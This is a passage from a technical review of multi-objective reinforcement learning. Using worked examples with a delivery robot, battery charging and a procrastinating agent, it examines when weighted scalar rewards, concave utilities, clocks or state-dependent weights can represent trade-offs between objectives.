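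The rovers had to observe three types of point, A, B and C, in that order, without knowing the order beforehand. The team received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. Local alignment would give almost no guidance, because most individual movements don't change whether the team succeeds. A selector judged on complete missions can still learn which behaviours lead to success, as long as some of its attempts succeed.

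The new system also let the researchers add skills after training. They made the type A points "sticky", so that a rover stopped if it came within 3 units too slowly, and then added behaviours that could get through the sticky area. The system soon learned to use these behaviours and its score rose to 1, while the group's earlier system, Multi-Fitness Learning, could not use them. The researchers didn't have to retrain the network that chose between groups. The new behaviours competed only with similar ones, so they could not disrupt the rest of the mission.

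These changes deal with the flat global reward, but people still have to supply the behaviours, and the mission still needs a single measure of success. The rovers now also need that measure in the field, because they use it to update each behaviour's record. Vamplew and Foale raised the same practical difficulty about agents that depend on their rewards after deployment. The 2018 table of alignments avoids it, since a program can build the whole table in simulation.

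In 2021, Dixit and Tumer, from the same group, introduced Behavior Exploration for Heterogeneous Teams, which searches for varied behaviours and concentrates on those that help the team. This kind of search could reduce the need for hand-made sub-rewards. Klinkhammer and colleagues named that need as an open problem, and they had no measure for telling a good sub-reward from a bad one.

### When the skills stop fitting

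*Influence-Focused Asymmetric Island Model* (Festa, Dixit and Tumer, 2024) comes closest in this line of work to testing safety. It compares several training methods, including Multi-Fitness Learning, in a simulation where eight harvesters collect resources, eight excavators clear obstacles, and the penalty for collisions is raised in stages.

Multi-Fitness Learning always learned fastest, although the comparison left out the time spent training its behaviours beforehand. It also lost the most performance as the penalty rose. The selector could choose between the pre-trained behaviours but couldn't make any of them more careful. Festa and colleagues' own method kept training the separate behaviours alongside the team task and let each type of machine practise with copies of the other. It learned more slowly but achieved better results than the other methods.

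This is a serious problem for using switching to handle a changing trade-off. If the hospital decides that collisions matter twice as much as before, a better arbitration rule won't help a robot whose policies all learned to drive under the old penalty. As with the stored policies that an agent re-weights, the designer would have to train careful policies in advance or let the existing ones keep learning after the penalty changes.

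A more recent project, also at Oregon State, blends specialist policies instead of switching between them. Thakar (2026), in *Towards Multiagent Coordination under Multiple Objectives and Sparse Rewards*, starts with policies that have each mastered one objective. The method looks for a gap in the range of available trade-offs and computes weights that would fill it. It then scores recorded actions on every objective, combines the scores with those weights, and trains a new policy to imitate the actions that score well.

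For the robot that could only drive fast or stop, this could produce a policy that drives at a moderate speed, provided the recordings include some moderate driving. On simulated walking and hopping robots, Thakar obtained a range of trade-offs comparable to established methods with at most a thousandth of the new experience, given the same trained specialists. So far the method works for single agents, and he plans to extend it to teams and to sparse rewards. Each blended policy has fixed weights, so a robot whose priorities change during a shift would still need a rule for switching between policies.

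## Can a fixed weighting reach the compromise that is wanted?

Thakar's method looks for weights that would produce a missing compromise, but sometimes no such weights exist. Suppose the delivery robot's owner scores each shift from 0 to 10 on performance and on longevity, and training can produce three policies. Performance has weight w and longevity has weight 1 − w.

| Policy | Performance | Longevity | Weighted score |
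|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Save | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) |

Sprint scores at least 5 when w is one half or more, and Save scores more than 5 when w is lower. Balanced always scores 4, so no value of w makes it the top-scoring policy, even if it is the one the owner wants. A designer who adjusts the weights by trial and error will see the robot switch abruptly between Save and Sprint as w passes one half.

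Each policy is a point on a graph with performance on one axis and longevity on the other. For any given weights, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best policy is the last point this line touches as it slides outwards. That point is always on the outer edge of the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. Here the outer edge is the straight line from Sprint to Save, where performance and longevity add up to 10. Balanced adds up to only 8, so the sliding line passes it before reaching the edge, and no fixed weights make it the best policy.

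Das and Dennis (1997) examined this weakness in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. It appears only when the set of best trade-offs has a dent. If Balanced scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie beyond the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

### The coin toss

A defender of fixed weights can reasonably reply that the robot could toss a coin before each shift and follow Sprint on heads and Save on tails. It would then average 5 for performance and 5 for longevity, which beats Balanced on both. Once coin tosses are allowed, Balanced is no longer Pareto-optimal, so it doesn't matter that no weights select it.

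Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, proved that when policies may choose actions at random, the average returns they can achieve on the goals form a shape with flat sides and no dents, so every Pareto-optimal policy is best under some set of positive weights. If policies may not randomize, some Pareto-optimal policies may not be best under any set of weights.

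According to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an owner who judges a policy by its average on each objective, and always welcomes an improvement in any of them, never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are objectives. With two objectives, a random choice between two such policies is enough.

However, weights can't set the odds of the coin, just as a fixed penalty couldn't make the robot choose the mixture that met its collision limit. At w = 0.5, Sprint, Save and every mixture of them score 5. Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend *Tchebycheff scalarization*, which looks at how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on each objective. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Leaving out a tiny constant that they add, the rule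 for the robot is

minimize max[ w(10 − performance), (1 − w)(10 − longevity) ]

With equal weights, Sprint and Save each have a largest shortfall of 5, Balanced has 3 and the even coin toss has 2.5. The rule selects the coin toss if the robot may randomize and Balanced if it may not. With a weight of 0.3 on performance, the rule selects the mixture that averages 3 for performance and 7 for longevity, so each setting of the weights produces its own mixture. But the formula applies to averages over whole runs, so a designer can't simply use it as the reward at each step.

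### Utility of the average and average utility

The coin toss doesn't help an owner who wants every shift to be balanced. Each shift still ends with 10 on one objective and 0 on the other, so the worse score is always 0, compared with 4 under Balanced.

As with the two hospital wards, the scalarized expected return (the utility of the average) and the expected scalarized return (the average utility) favour different policies. Here G is the list of totals from one run, and the utility u is the smaller of the two totals:

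| Policy | Utility of the average, u(E[G]) | Average utility, E[u(G)] |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint or Save | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the two criteria coincide when u is linear but can favour different policies when it is not. It also describes a third option, which applies u to the reward at each step and sums the results. This would work badly for the robot, because if it earned performance at some steps and longevity at others, the smaller reward would be 0 at every step, even in a perfectly balanced shift.

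*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends judging a policy by the utility of its average return when people will use the policy many times and the returns accumulate. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a commuter who can put up with a rare slow journey if driving is usually quick, so the average matters. Its other example is a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about their own cure and side effects, so a good average across other patients doesn't make up for a bad result.

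Longevity is usually more like the commute, because wear accumulates. Over 250 shifts, a robot that tosses its coin every morning will total about 1,250 on each objective, against 1,000 for Balanced. Heads and tails won't come out exactly even, but the smaller total will still average about 1,190, so the coin toss beats Balanced even if the owner applies u to the whole year's totals. If the robot instead tosses the coin once for its whole life, the smaller total is 0 again. The period the owner chooses can therefore matter as much as the formula.

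Safety from serious injury is more like the treatment, so the owner should judge each run separately and then average the results. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls average utility "naturally risk-aware", but this depends on the utility function u. If u is linear, one terrible run and nine good ones can score as well as ten mediocre ones. Minor scrapes are closer to wear, since a hospital might count them by the year.

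### Which rules a scalar reward can reproduce

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out which ways of combining objectives have an exact scalar equivalent. They consider any rule that takes a policy's average return on each objective, J₁ to Jₖ, and uses these averages to rank all policies. Their theorem states that if any Markov scalar reward produces the same ranking, then so does a weighted sum with constant weights:

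R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

The states, actions and discount factor must stay the same.

The proof uses the number of times a policy is expected to visit each combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each of these visit counts by the reward for that combination and adding up the results gives the policy's average return. The return from the scalar reward is therefore linear in the visit counts, and so is each J. If the scalar return depends on the visit counts only through the Js, it has to be a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate compare this to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must, under certain conditions, be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

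The paper applies the theorem to four rules, and the coin toss is a quick test for three of them. Under any scalar reward, the toss scores halfway between Sprint and Save, so it can't beat both. A rule that ranks the toss above both therefore has no scalar equivalent.

| Rule | What it favours | Result for the robot | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | The highest worst average | The toss scores 5, Sprint and Save score 0 | One objective is never above any other |
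| MaxSat | The most objectives at or above their thresholds | With thresholds of 4, the toss meets two, Sprint and Save one each | Every threshold is met by all policies or by none |
| ConSat | The highest performance, provided longevity reaches a threshold | With a threshold of 4, the toss has a performance of 5, Save has 0 and Sprint fails | All policies reach the threshold, none exceeds it, or both rewards rank policies alike |

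The fourth rule, LexMax, ranks objectives in strict order of priority. Suppose performance comes first and longevity only breaks ties. Even a tiny gain in performance must then outweigh any loss of longevity, which requires giving longevity a weight of 0. But with that weight, the reward can't break ties. For example, a robot that sprints on 40% of its shifts and saves on the rest averages (4, 6). LexMax ranks this above Balanced at (4, 4), but the reward scores them equally. LexMax has a scalar equivalent only in degenerate cases, such as when all the objectives rank policies in the same order.

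All four rules use only whole-run averages, so the theorem doesn't apply to the two-wheeled robot whose reward gives balance more weight as it tilts. That reward is a Markov scalar, but its ranking of policies depends on when the robot makes progress as well as how much. Skalse and Abate's result is therefore an argument against constant weights, not against every scalar reward.

### When only the best policy has to match

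In Skalse and Abate's theorem, a scalar reward is equivalent to the original rule only if both put all policies in the same order. They also show that if only the best policy has to match, a suitable scalar reward exists for any *stationary deterministic* policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. The designer gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. If Balanced is such a policy, this reward makes it the best one, although no weighted sum of performance and longevity can.

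The method doesn't work for the coin toss, because any reward that made the mixture best would make Sprint and Save equally good. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only best policy.

To write the reward for Balanced, the designer must already know what Balanced does in every state, which is usually what training is meant to discover. Skalse and Abate add that training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy. The reward therefore also has to score correctly the imperfect policies that training might produce.

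This is a good reason to want a reward that does more than identify the best policy, but not to demand a perfect ranking. A reward that puts two useless policies in the wrong order may do no harm. Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar reward can't copy a non-linear rule exactly, but they leave open how much worse a robot could behave if it were trained on a scalar approximation.

### Which axiom each rule breaks

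A non-linear utility of averages breaks the independence axiom, as in the example of the two wards. MaxMin breaks it by ranking Sprint and Save equally but the coin toss above both. MaxSat and ConSat also break independence, while LexMax breaks continuity. Adding a record of the past to the state can't repair any of these rules, because the value of one run depends on what happens in other runs.

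An average utility can break only temporal γ-indifference, as it does in Vamplew and Foale's fairness example.

Suppose two Markov rewards use the same discount factor, which is at least 0.5, and rank every conceivable run in the same order. Skalse and Abate's second theorem shows that the return from one is then the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. A designer therefore can't write a Markov reward whose return is, for example, the logarithm or the square root of the original return.

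This rules out the standard ways of expressing caution. A cautious person may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Whether the gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and the present step may not contain that information. The theorem allows for exceptions in particular environments, such as those where an agent can reach each state by only one path, so the past can be inferred from the state. In other environments, the designer can add the running totals to the state.

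Skalse and Abate also use memory to explain why MaxMin has no scalar equivalent. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward on one objective and a reward on another. They suggest that its best choice may depend on what it has collected so far. That is true if the owner cares about the lower of the two totals in each run. But they define MaxMin by averages, and an agent that tosses a coin at every step gets equal averages without remembering anything.

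### Concave utilities

Taking the smaller total is a harsh rule, because it ignores any improvement in the larger one. A *concave* utility, which gives diminishing returns, is gentler. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested several such functions. The one that did best overall is

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

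The agent applies f to each objective and adds the results. Balanced scores 2 ln 5, or about 3.2, while Sprint and Save score ln 11, or about 2.4, so the agent chooses Balanced. A result of −3 on one objective lowers the score by about 19, and offsetting that would take a gain of nearly 200 million on the other. The coin toss scores 3.6 if the agent applies f to the averages and 2.4 if it applies f to each shift, so using f doesn't settle the argument about the coin toss.

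Smith and colleagues tested their agents in small grid worlds, with one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects. In the Doors world, the quickest route to the goal passes through two doors, and the agent should close them behind it. A separate score, which the agent doesn't see, deducts 10 points for each door left open. They compared the concave function with a plain sum of the two rewards and with a method that must reach a safety threshold before it considers the task. These were the average scores after 5,000 training runs:

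| World | Plain sum | Concave | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Doors | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

The concave agent did better than the threshold agent during training in every world except Sokoban. There the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the concave agent usually pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be moved again.

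A weighted sum can find the careful solutions, but the plain sum in the table had the wrong weights. Smith and colleagues repeated the tests with the side-effect reward multiplied by 100, which for a sum is the same as raising its weight. The sum then scored 36, 43 and 40 in the first three worlds, matching the best results in the table. The concave function's advantage was that it needed less tuning. In Doors it scored 43 under eight of the nine scalings they tried, compared with four for the sum.

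In another of their tests, which is closer to the three-policy example, an agent moves between a food tile and a drink tile with an empty tile in the middle. Collecting food uses up drink, collecting drink uses up food, and standing on the empty tile uses up a little of both. The agent trained on a sum settled on one resource to avoid the loss from crossing the empty tile. The concave agent went back and forth and gained some of each.

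No other fixed weights would have made the first agent alternate. Whatever the weights, one of the two resource tiles gives the highest weighted reward per step, so an agent already there has nothing to gain by leaving. The concave agent could do better partly because its state included a record of past rewards, which showed which resource was short.

A utility function can also flatten too much. Smith and colleagues added a gold tile and compared their function with an older one that barely rises once a total is positive. When the gold tile was richest, the agent using their function spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting gold, while the agent using the older function spent 40.

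### Fixed weights in language-model training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that training language models with fixed reward weights misses good compromises, because a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly.

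One of their methods increases the reward when the model reaches a combination of scores that extends the best trade-offs found so far. They compared it with fixed weights, using three training algorithms and three sets of weights. The method did better on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons, and the other five were mixed. In one of those four, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.5%, the average answer shrank from 837 to 827 tokens, and clarity improved slightly.

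This method multiplies the whole reward by the same factor, so the relative weights of accuracy and brevity never change. A second method changes those weights during training, and Lu and colleagues report that it beat three fixed weightings on every objective.

However, a win on every objective is not evidence of a dent. A model that beats another on every objective also has a higher weighted sum, so the fixed-weight models must have fallen short of the best result for their own weights. Changing the weights seems to have improved training, perhaps by moving effort away from objectives the model had already mastered, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

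In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write text that was both positive and long. A fixed weighted sum did not balance the two well, and their own method did better on both. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. When Lu and colleagues rebuilt the method for their mathematics problems, models trained with it solved 34% to 38% of them, compared with 78% to 84% for models trained with fixed weights. The original code wasn't available, so they worked from the published description, and errors in their version may explain the low scores.

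There is also a theoretical reason to expect few dents. Developers usually penalize a language model for drifting too far from its starting version. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that with such a penalty, and under some technical conditions, every Pareto-optimal result is best for some set of weights. This holds even though the parameters affect the results non-linearly, because dents depend only on which results are achievable. However, the conditions assume that training can choose among all possible policies, and a real network can represent only some of them.

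Jiang and colleagues describe a more ordinary problem, which is that evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced compromises. The same change in the weights can shift the results a lot in one part of the range and hardly at all in another. Their method measures these shifts and chooses new weights to fill the gaps between compromises. A designer whose first few weightings miss the desired compromise may therefore only need to try weights between them.

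Direct comparisons are scarce. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) includes one from outside language models, on reducing a classifier's bias. A weighted sum found trade-offs similar to those of a method that can reach into dents, but it required trying more weightings. Non-linear formulas can also be hard to train with. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that formulas that could reach dents in theory had problems when used with PPO, a common training algorithm. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarization handled dents better than weighted sums did, but still had difficulty when the front also had gaps.

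*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) repeats the argument about dents and adds that weights let a gain in helpfulness offset a safety violation. For language models, the second objection is stronger. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can behave like the coin toss, giving a helpful but dangerous answer half the time and a useless refusal the other half. Its average helpfulness and safety may look balanced even though no user gets a balanced answer.

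When each answer is a complete run, the designer can prevent this with a scalar reward that applies a non-linear utility to each answer. OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety scores is an example. If Sprint, Balanced and Save were answers instead of shifts, their products would be 0, 16 and 0, and the coin toss would average 0. The robot's shift lasts thousands of steps, so an equivalent reward for the robot would also have to depend on what happened earlier in the shift.

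## Can one reward follow a trade-off that changes with state and time?

Sprint, Balanced and Save each apply one compromise to a whole shift. An owner may want the compromise to change, so that the robot drives gently for most of its life and hard at the end.

### Ten missions left

Suppose the delivery robot has ten missions left before the hospital scraps it. Driving hard delivers 2 extra parcels on that mission, but the wear slows the robot down and costs it half a parcel on every later mission. If m missions are still to come, driving hard changes the total number of deliveries by

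2 − 0.5m

Driving hard gives a net gain only when m is less than 4, so the robot should drive hard on its last four missions. Doing so adds 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 parcels, or 5 in all. Driving hard on all ten missions would gain 20 parcels but lose 22.5.

If the designer sets a constant penalty p for wear, every hard mission earns 2 − p. The robot then can't distinguish the first mission from the last by their reward.

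| Price on wear | Hard missions | Change in deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | All ten | −2.5 |
| Above 2 | None | 0 |
| 0.5 for each mission to come | Last four | +5 |

At a price of exactly 2, the robot has no reason to prefer one schedule over another. No constant price leads it to the schedule that gains 5.

The designer can reward only deliveries, at 1 per parcel, with no separate penalty for wear, provided the state includes the robot's wear and the number of missions left. Wear still matters because it reduces later deliveries. Working backwards from the last mission, the agent finds that the most it can gain is 2 parcels with one mission left, 3.5 with two, 4.5 with three and 5 with four or more. Maximizing deliveries alone therefore leads it to the right schedule.

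In that solution, wear carries an implicit penalty of half a parcel for each mission to come, so the penalty falls from 4.5 parcels on the first mission to 0 on the last. A designer who knows this can put the changing penalty directly in the reward, which is still one number per step. The first attempt failed because the penalty was constant and the robot had no clock.

The discount factor also has to be right. These totals count every mission equally (γ = 1). With γ = 0.9 per mission, later losses count for less, and the robot starts driving hard two missions too early, for a gain of 4.5. With γ = 0.8, the discounted losses never add up to 2 parcels, so even with a clock the robot drives hard every time and ends up at −2.5.

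A time limit can also change the balance between speed and safety. Pardo and colleagues built a task in which a car is in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward 50% of the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit before time runs out.

Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and the remaining 10% of overtaking attempts leave it where it is. With one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%. With two steps left, it should wait once, then overtake if it has not reached the exit. That succeeds 90% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), against 88% for overtaking at once (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8). In the experiment, an agent with a clock learned to adjust its risks to the time left and the distance to go. Agents without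 a clock settled on inferior strategies that depended only on the car's position.

But the clock must be accurate. If the hospital decides after the tenth mission to keep the robot for five more, the wear from its four hard missions will reduce its deliveries by 10 parcels. Even if it drives hard at the right moments from then on, its total gain will be 0, whereas a robot whose clock had covered all fifteen missions from the start would have gained 5.

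Pardo and colleagues point out the same danger in their hopping robot, which would fall over if the run continued after its "photo finish". When a time limit exists only for convenience in training, they recommend that the agent treat the cut-off as an interruption and add its estimate of the rewards that would have followed. A hopper trained this way in runs of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

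### A battery that ages

Charging a battery involves a similar trade-off. A high current saves time but shortens the battery's life, partly through *lithium plating*, in which metallic lithium builds up inside the cell. In *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging*, Yuan, Li and Zou (2026) trained an agent to charge a simulated lithium-ion cell from 20% to 80%.

Every 20 seconds the agent sets the current. Its state consists of the voltage, the charge level and an estimate of the cell's health, which is its present capacity as a fraction of its capacity when new. The reward adds four penalties with fixed weights:

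- for being far from the target charge
- for exceeding a soft voltage limit, which depends on the cell's health
- for high current and recent loss of health
- for abrupt changes in current

The agent also gets a bonus for completing the charge. Two hard limits are separate from the reward: the current can't exceed 10 amps, and charging stops if the voltage reaches 4.5 volts.

The trained agent charged quickly when the cell was new and more slowly as it aged. The robot's best schedule is the reverse, with the hard missions last. Each hard mission loses the robot the same half a parcel on every later mission, so wear matters least when fewer missions are left. Yuan and colleagues explain that an old cell is more vulnerable to plating, so hard charging does more harm late in its life.

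They measured lifetime in full cycles, meaning the total charge delivered before health fell to 80%, divided by the cell's original capacity. The health estimates in these tests had random errors of about 2%.

| Method | Average charge (minutes) | Lifetime (full cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard charging | 26.2 | 902 |
| Fixed three-stage current | 26.9 | 1,074 |
| Agent, simpler reward, raw health estimate | 24.9 | 679 |
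| Agent, simpler reward, smoothed estimate | 24.8 | 1,017 |
| Agent, full reward, smoothed estimate | 26.0 | 1,096 |

The best agent made the cell last 21.4% longer than standard charging did, at about the same speed, but the fixed three-stage rule, which ignores the cell's health, came within 2% of it. The 1,096 figure comes from a single trained policy. When Yuan and colleagues trained five policies with a different smoothing method, the average was 1,018, better than standard charging but worse than the three-stage rule. With larger errors in the health estimate, the five-policy average was 1,129, though the difference between the two averages could be due to chance. The experiment shows that a scalar reward with fixed weights can produce a schedule that changes with age, but not that such a schedule clearly beats a good fixed one.

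For the two agents with the simpler reward, the results depended on how reliable the health estimates were. Raw estimates led to a shorter life than standard charging, which uses no health information, and smoothing the estimates added about 340 cycles.

The weights still determine how charging speed trades off against cell life. When Yuan and colleagues removed the third penalty, charging became 17% faster and cell life fell by 12%, averaged over three training runs.

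They attribute the agent's growing caution to its long-horizon objective, but its discount factor makes this doubtful. With γ = 0.995 and about 78 steps per charge, a loss ten charges away is discounted to about 2% of its value. The agent more likely slows down because of the penalties it receives during each charge. If so, the designers did the long-term planning when they wrote those penalties. The simulation also kept the cell near a fixed temperature, so the agent would need a larger state and retraining to handle a cold or hot battery.

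### When the right action depends on the past

In Vamplew and Foale's fairness example, if the state includes both totals, the reward can be the increase in the smaller one, but the agent then has more states to learn about.

Suppose the robot can deliver up to 20 parcels a shift to each of two wards. Each ward's total has 21 possible values, so every original state becomes 21 × 21 = 441 states. With a third ward, every original state becomes 9,261 states. An agent that learns each state's value separately would need to experience all of them.

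A designer can sometimes store less. With two wards, the increase in the smaller total depends only on which ward is ahead and by how much, so it is enough to store the difference between the totals. That difference has only 41 possible values.

Neural networks reduce the problem further because they can generalize between similar totals. According to *AETDICE (2026)*, which presents a method for learning from recorded data, the network needs an extra input only for each objective that affects utility non-linearly. The network hardly grows, but the recordings must cover a wider range of totals. If they include only balanced shifts, the robot may act poorly when one ward is ten parcels behind.

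The totals must also be available after training. Where the real rewards are too expensive to measure, Vamplew and Foale suggest predicting them with a learned model, but they show that the agent should then train with the predictions too. They extend the fairness example with a safe route that always ends with (3, 3). The original route is risky because its first reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random.

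If the agent can see the real rewards, it should still take the risky route, for a utility of 4. A model of average rewards will give (2, 2) after the first step, whichever reward the agent received. An agent that trained with real rewards but now relies on this model will choose wrongly half the time, so its utility will average 2. An agent that trained with the model from the start would learn to take the safe route and get 3. The designer therefore needs to know before training what the robot will be able to measure in the hospital.

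Harm can also build up on several timescales at once. In an example from *It's a matter of timescale*, three workers share three toxic tasks for 30 days. A dose above about 25 in a day or about 400 in a month is harmful. If the most experienced worker always does the most toxic task, the average dose is a safe 17.5 a day but adds up to 525 over the month. An agent that considered only daily doses mostly kept the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. One that considered each month's total rotated them, which kept the totals near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit.

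One reward could cover both limits if the state included each worker's running total. But no schedule can satisfy both on average, because the other two workers would exceed the daily limit on the most toxic task. When the researchers optimized daily, monthly and long-run safety together, the agent usually gave that task to the least experienced worker, whose average dose would be 56 a day. Their utility function adds up the workers' safety, so even a policy that accounts for the right periods can score well by protecting two workers and sacrificing the third.

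### Two objectives with different discount factors

A clock or a running total is enough if all the objectives share a discount factor. A different problem arises when the owner cares about fast deliveries mainly today but cares about the robot's condition next month almost as much as its condition now.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with a procrastinator who chooses between work and play every day. A day of play earns a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its discounted rewards from play and work.

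| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, and if it recalculates each day, it will always decide to play that day and start work the next. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans. A robot could put off gentle driving in the same way, always planning to start on the next shift.

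No Markov reward on the original state can fix this. Every day looks the same to the agent, so each action must earn the same reward every day. Either one action is always better or the agent is indifferent between them, and in either case the agent has no reason to play exactly once.

Averaging the two objectives' discount weights doesn't help. If the objectives count equally, the average weight on a reward is 1 today, 0.70 tomorrow, 0.53 the day after and 0.43 the day after that. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises from 0.70 to 0.76 to 0.81, and approaches 0.9. The agent is therefore less patient about near delays than distant ones, so its preferences change as the future gets closer.

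Economists already knew of this problem in groups of people. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) cites work from 2015 showing that a planner who combines people with different discount rates can become inconsistent over time. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) describes the same inconsistency when a company combines the preferences of shareholders who differ in patience.

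### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis asks whether a better way of combining the objectives could avoid the problem. He sets four axioms for preferences over *prospects*, each of which is a starting state and a policy to follow from it.

1. *Rational preferences*: each objective's preferences, and the combined preferences, satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. *Dynamic consistency*: if the agent prefers one way of continuing after today's action, it still prefers it once it has taken the action. The procrastinator breaks this axiom.
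3. *Pareto indifference*: if every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combination.
4. *Technical conditions*: the method works for any preferences the objectives might have, and each objective can affect the result.

Each objective on its own satisfies the first two axioms. The theorem is that no combined preference can satisfy all four if there are at least three policies and none of them is a mixture of the other two.

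The proof combines two earlier results. The first two axioms imply that, for each objective and for the combination, the value of a prospect is today's reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. By Harsanyi's theorem, the first and third axioms imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values plus a constant, with the same weights in every state.

Suppose an agent with two objectives takes some action today and then continues in one of two ways. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which the first continuation beats the second on each objective, as judged tomorrow. Today's reward is the same either way, so it cancels out. There are two ways to calculate how much better the first continuation is today:

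discount each objective, then add: w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

add the objectives, then discount: γ_c(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

Here γ_c is the combined discount factor. The two answers must agree for every pair of continuations. When a pair is equally good for the second objective (D₂ = 0), they agree only if γ_c = γ₁. When a pair is equally good for the first (D₁ = 0), they agree only if γ_c = γ₂. For the procrastinator, γ_c would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

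Pitis finds the two pairs by mixing two policies in the right proportions and comparing each mixture with a third policy, so the theorem needs three policies.

### Letting the weights remember

The way out is to drop the requirement that the weights stay the same. After each step, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor:

wᵢ ← wᵢ·γᵢ

For the procrastinator, both weights start at 1. After one day of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent now prefers to work, as it had planned.

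To turn this into an ordinary reward, the designer adds a factor yᵢ to the state for each objective. It starts at 1 and changes at every step:

yᵢ ← yᵢ·γᵢ/γ_c

The reward is the sum of wᵢyᵢRᵢ, where the wᵢ are the original weights, and the agent discounts it by γ_c. This method needs only one extra number per objective, whereas storing the whole history would make the number of states grow exponentially with the history's length. If the discount factors are constant, a step counter is enough, because each yᵢ depends only on how many steps have passed.

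Pitis concludes that the theorem "pushes Sutton's reward hypothesis to its limits". The theorem rules out a Markov reward on the original state, so a designer who combines objectives with different discount factors must also add a record to the state. With that record, the agent still maximizes a single number, so the theorem is not an argument against scalar rewards in general.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, extend the idea to an agent that serves several people. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Renovating it would cost each of them $1 million in the year of the work and raise their earnings to $6 million a year afterwards. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. Their formula gives these values, in millions of dollars:

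| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate the hotel at once and Bob never would, but the total is highest if they wait exactly two years. The agent has to count the years, even though what each choice pays Alice and Bob doesn't change from year to year. If it restarted the calculation every two years, it would postpone the work by two more years each time and never renovate the hotel.

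Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always maximize the total with a strategy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. Unless two discount factors are extremely close, an algorithm can find such a strategy in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. A strategy that ignores the step count can earn a lower total, and it is no easier to compute. Deciding whether such a strategy can reach a given total is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

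### Whose preferences count later?

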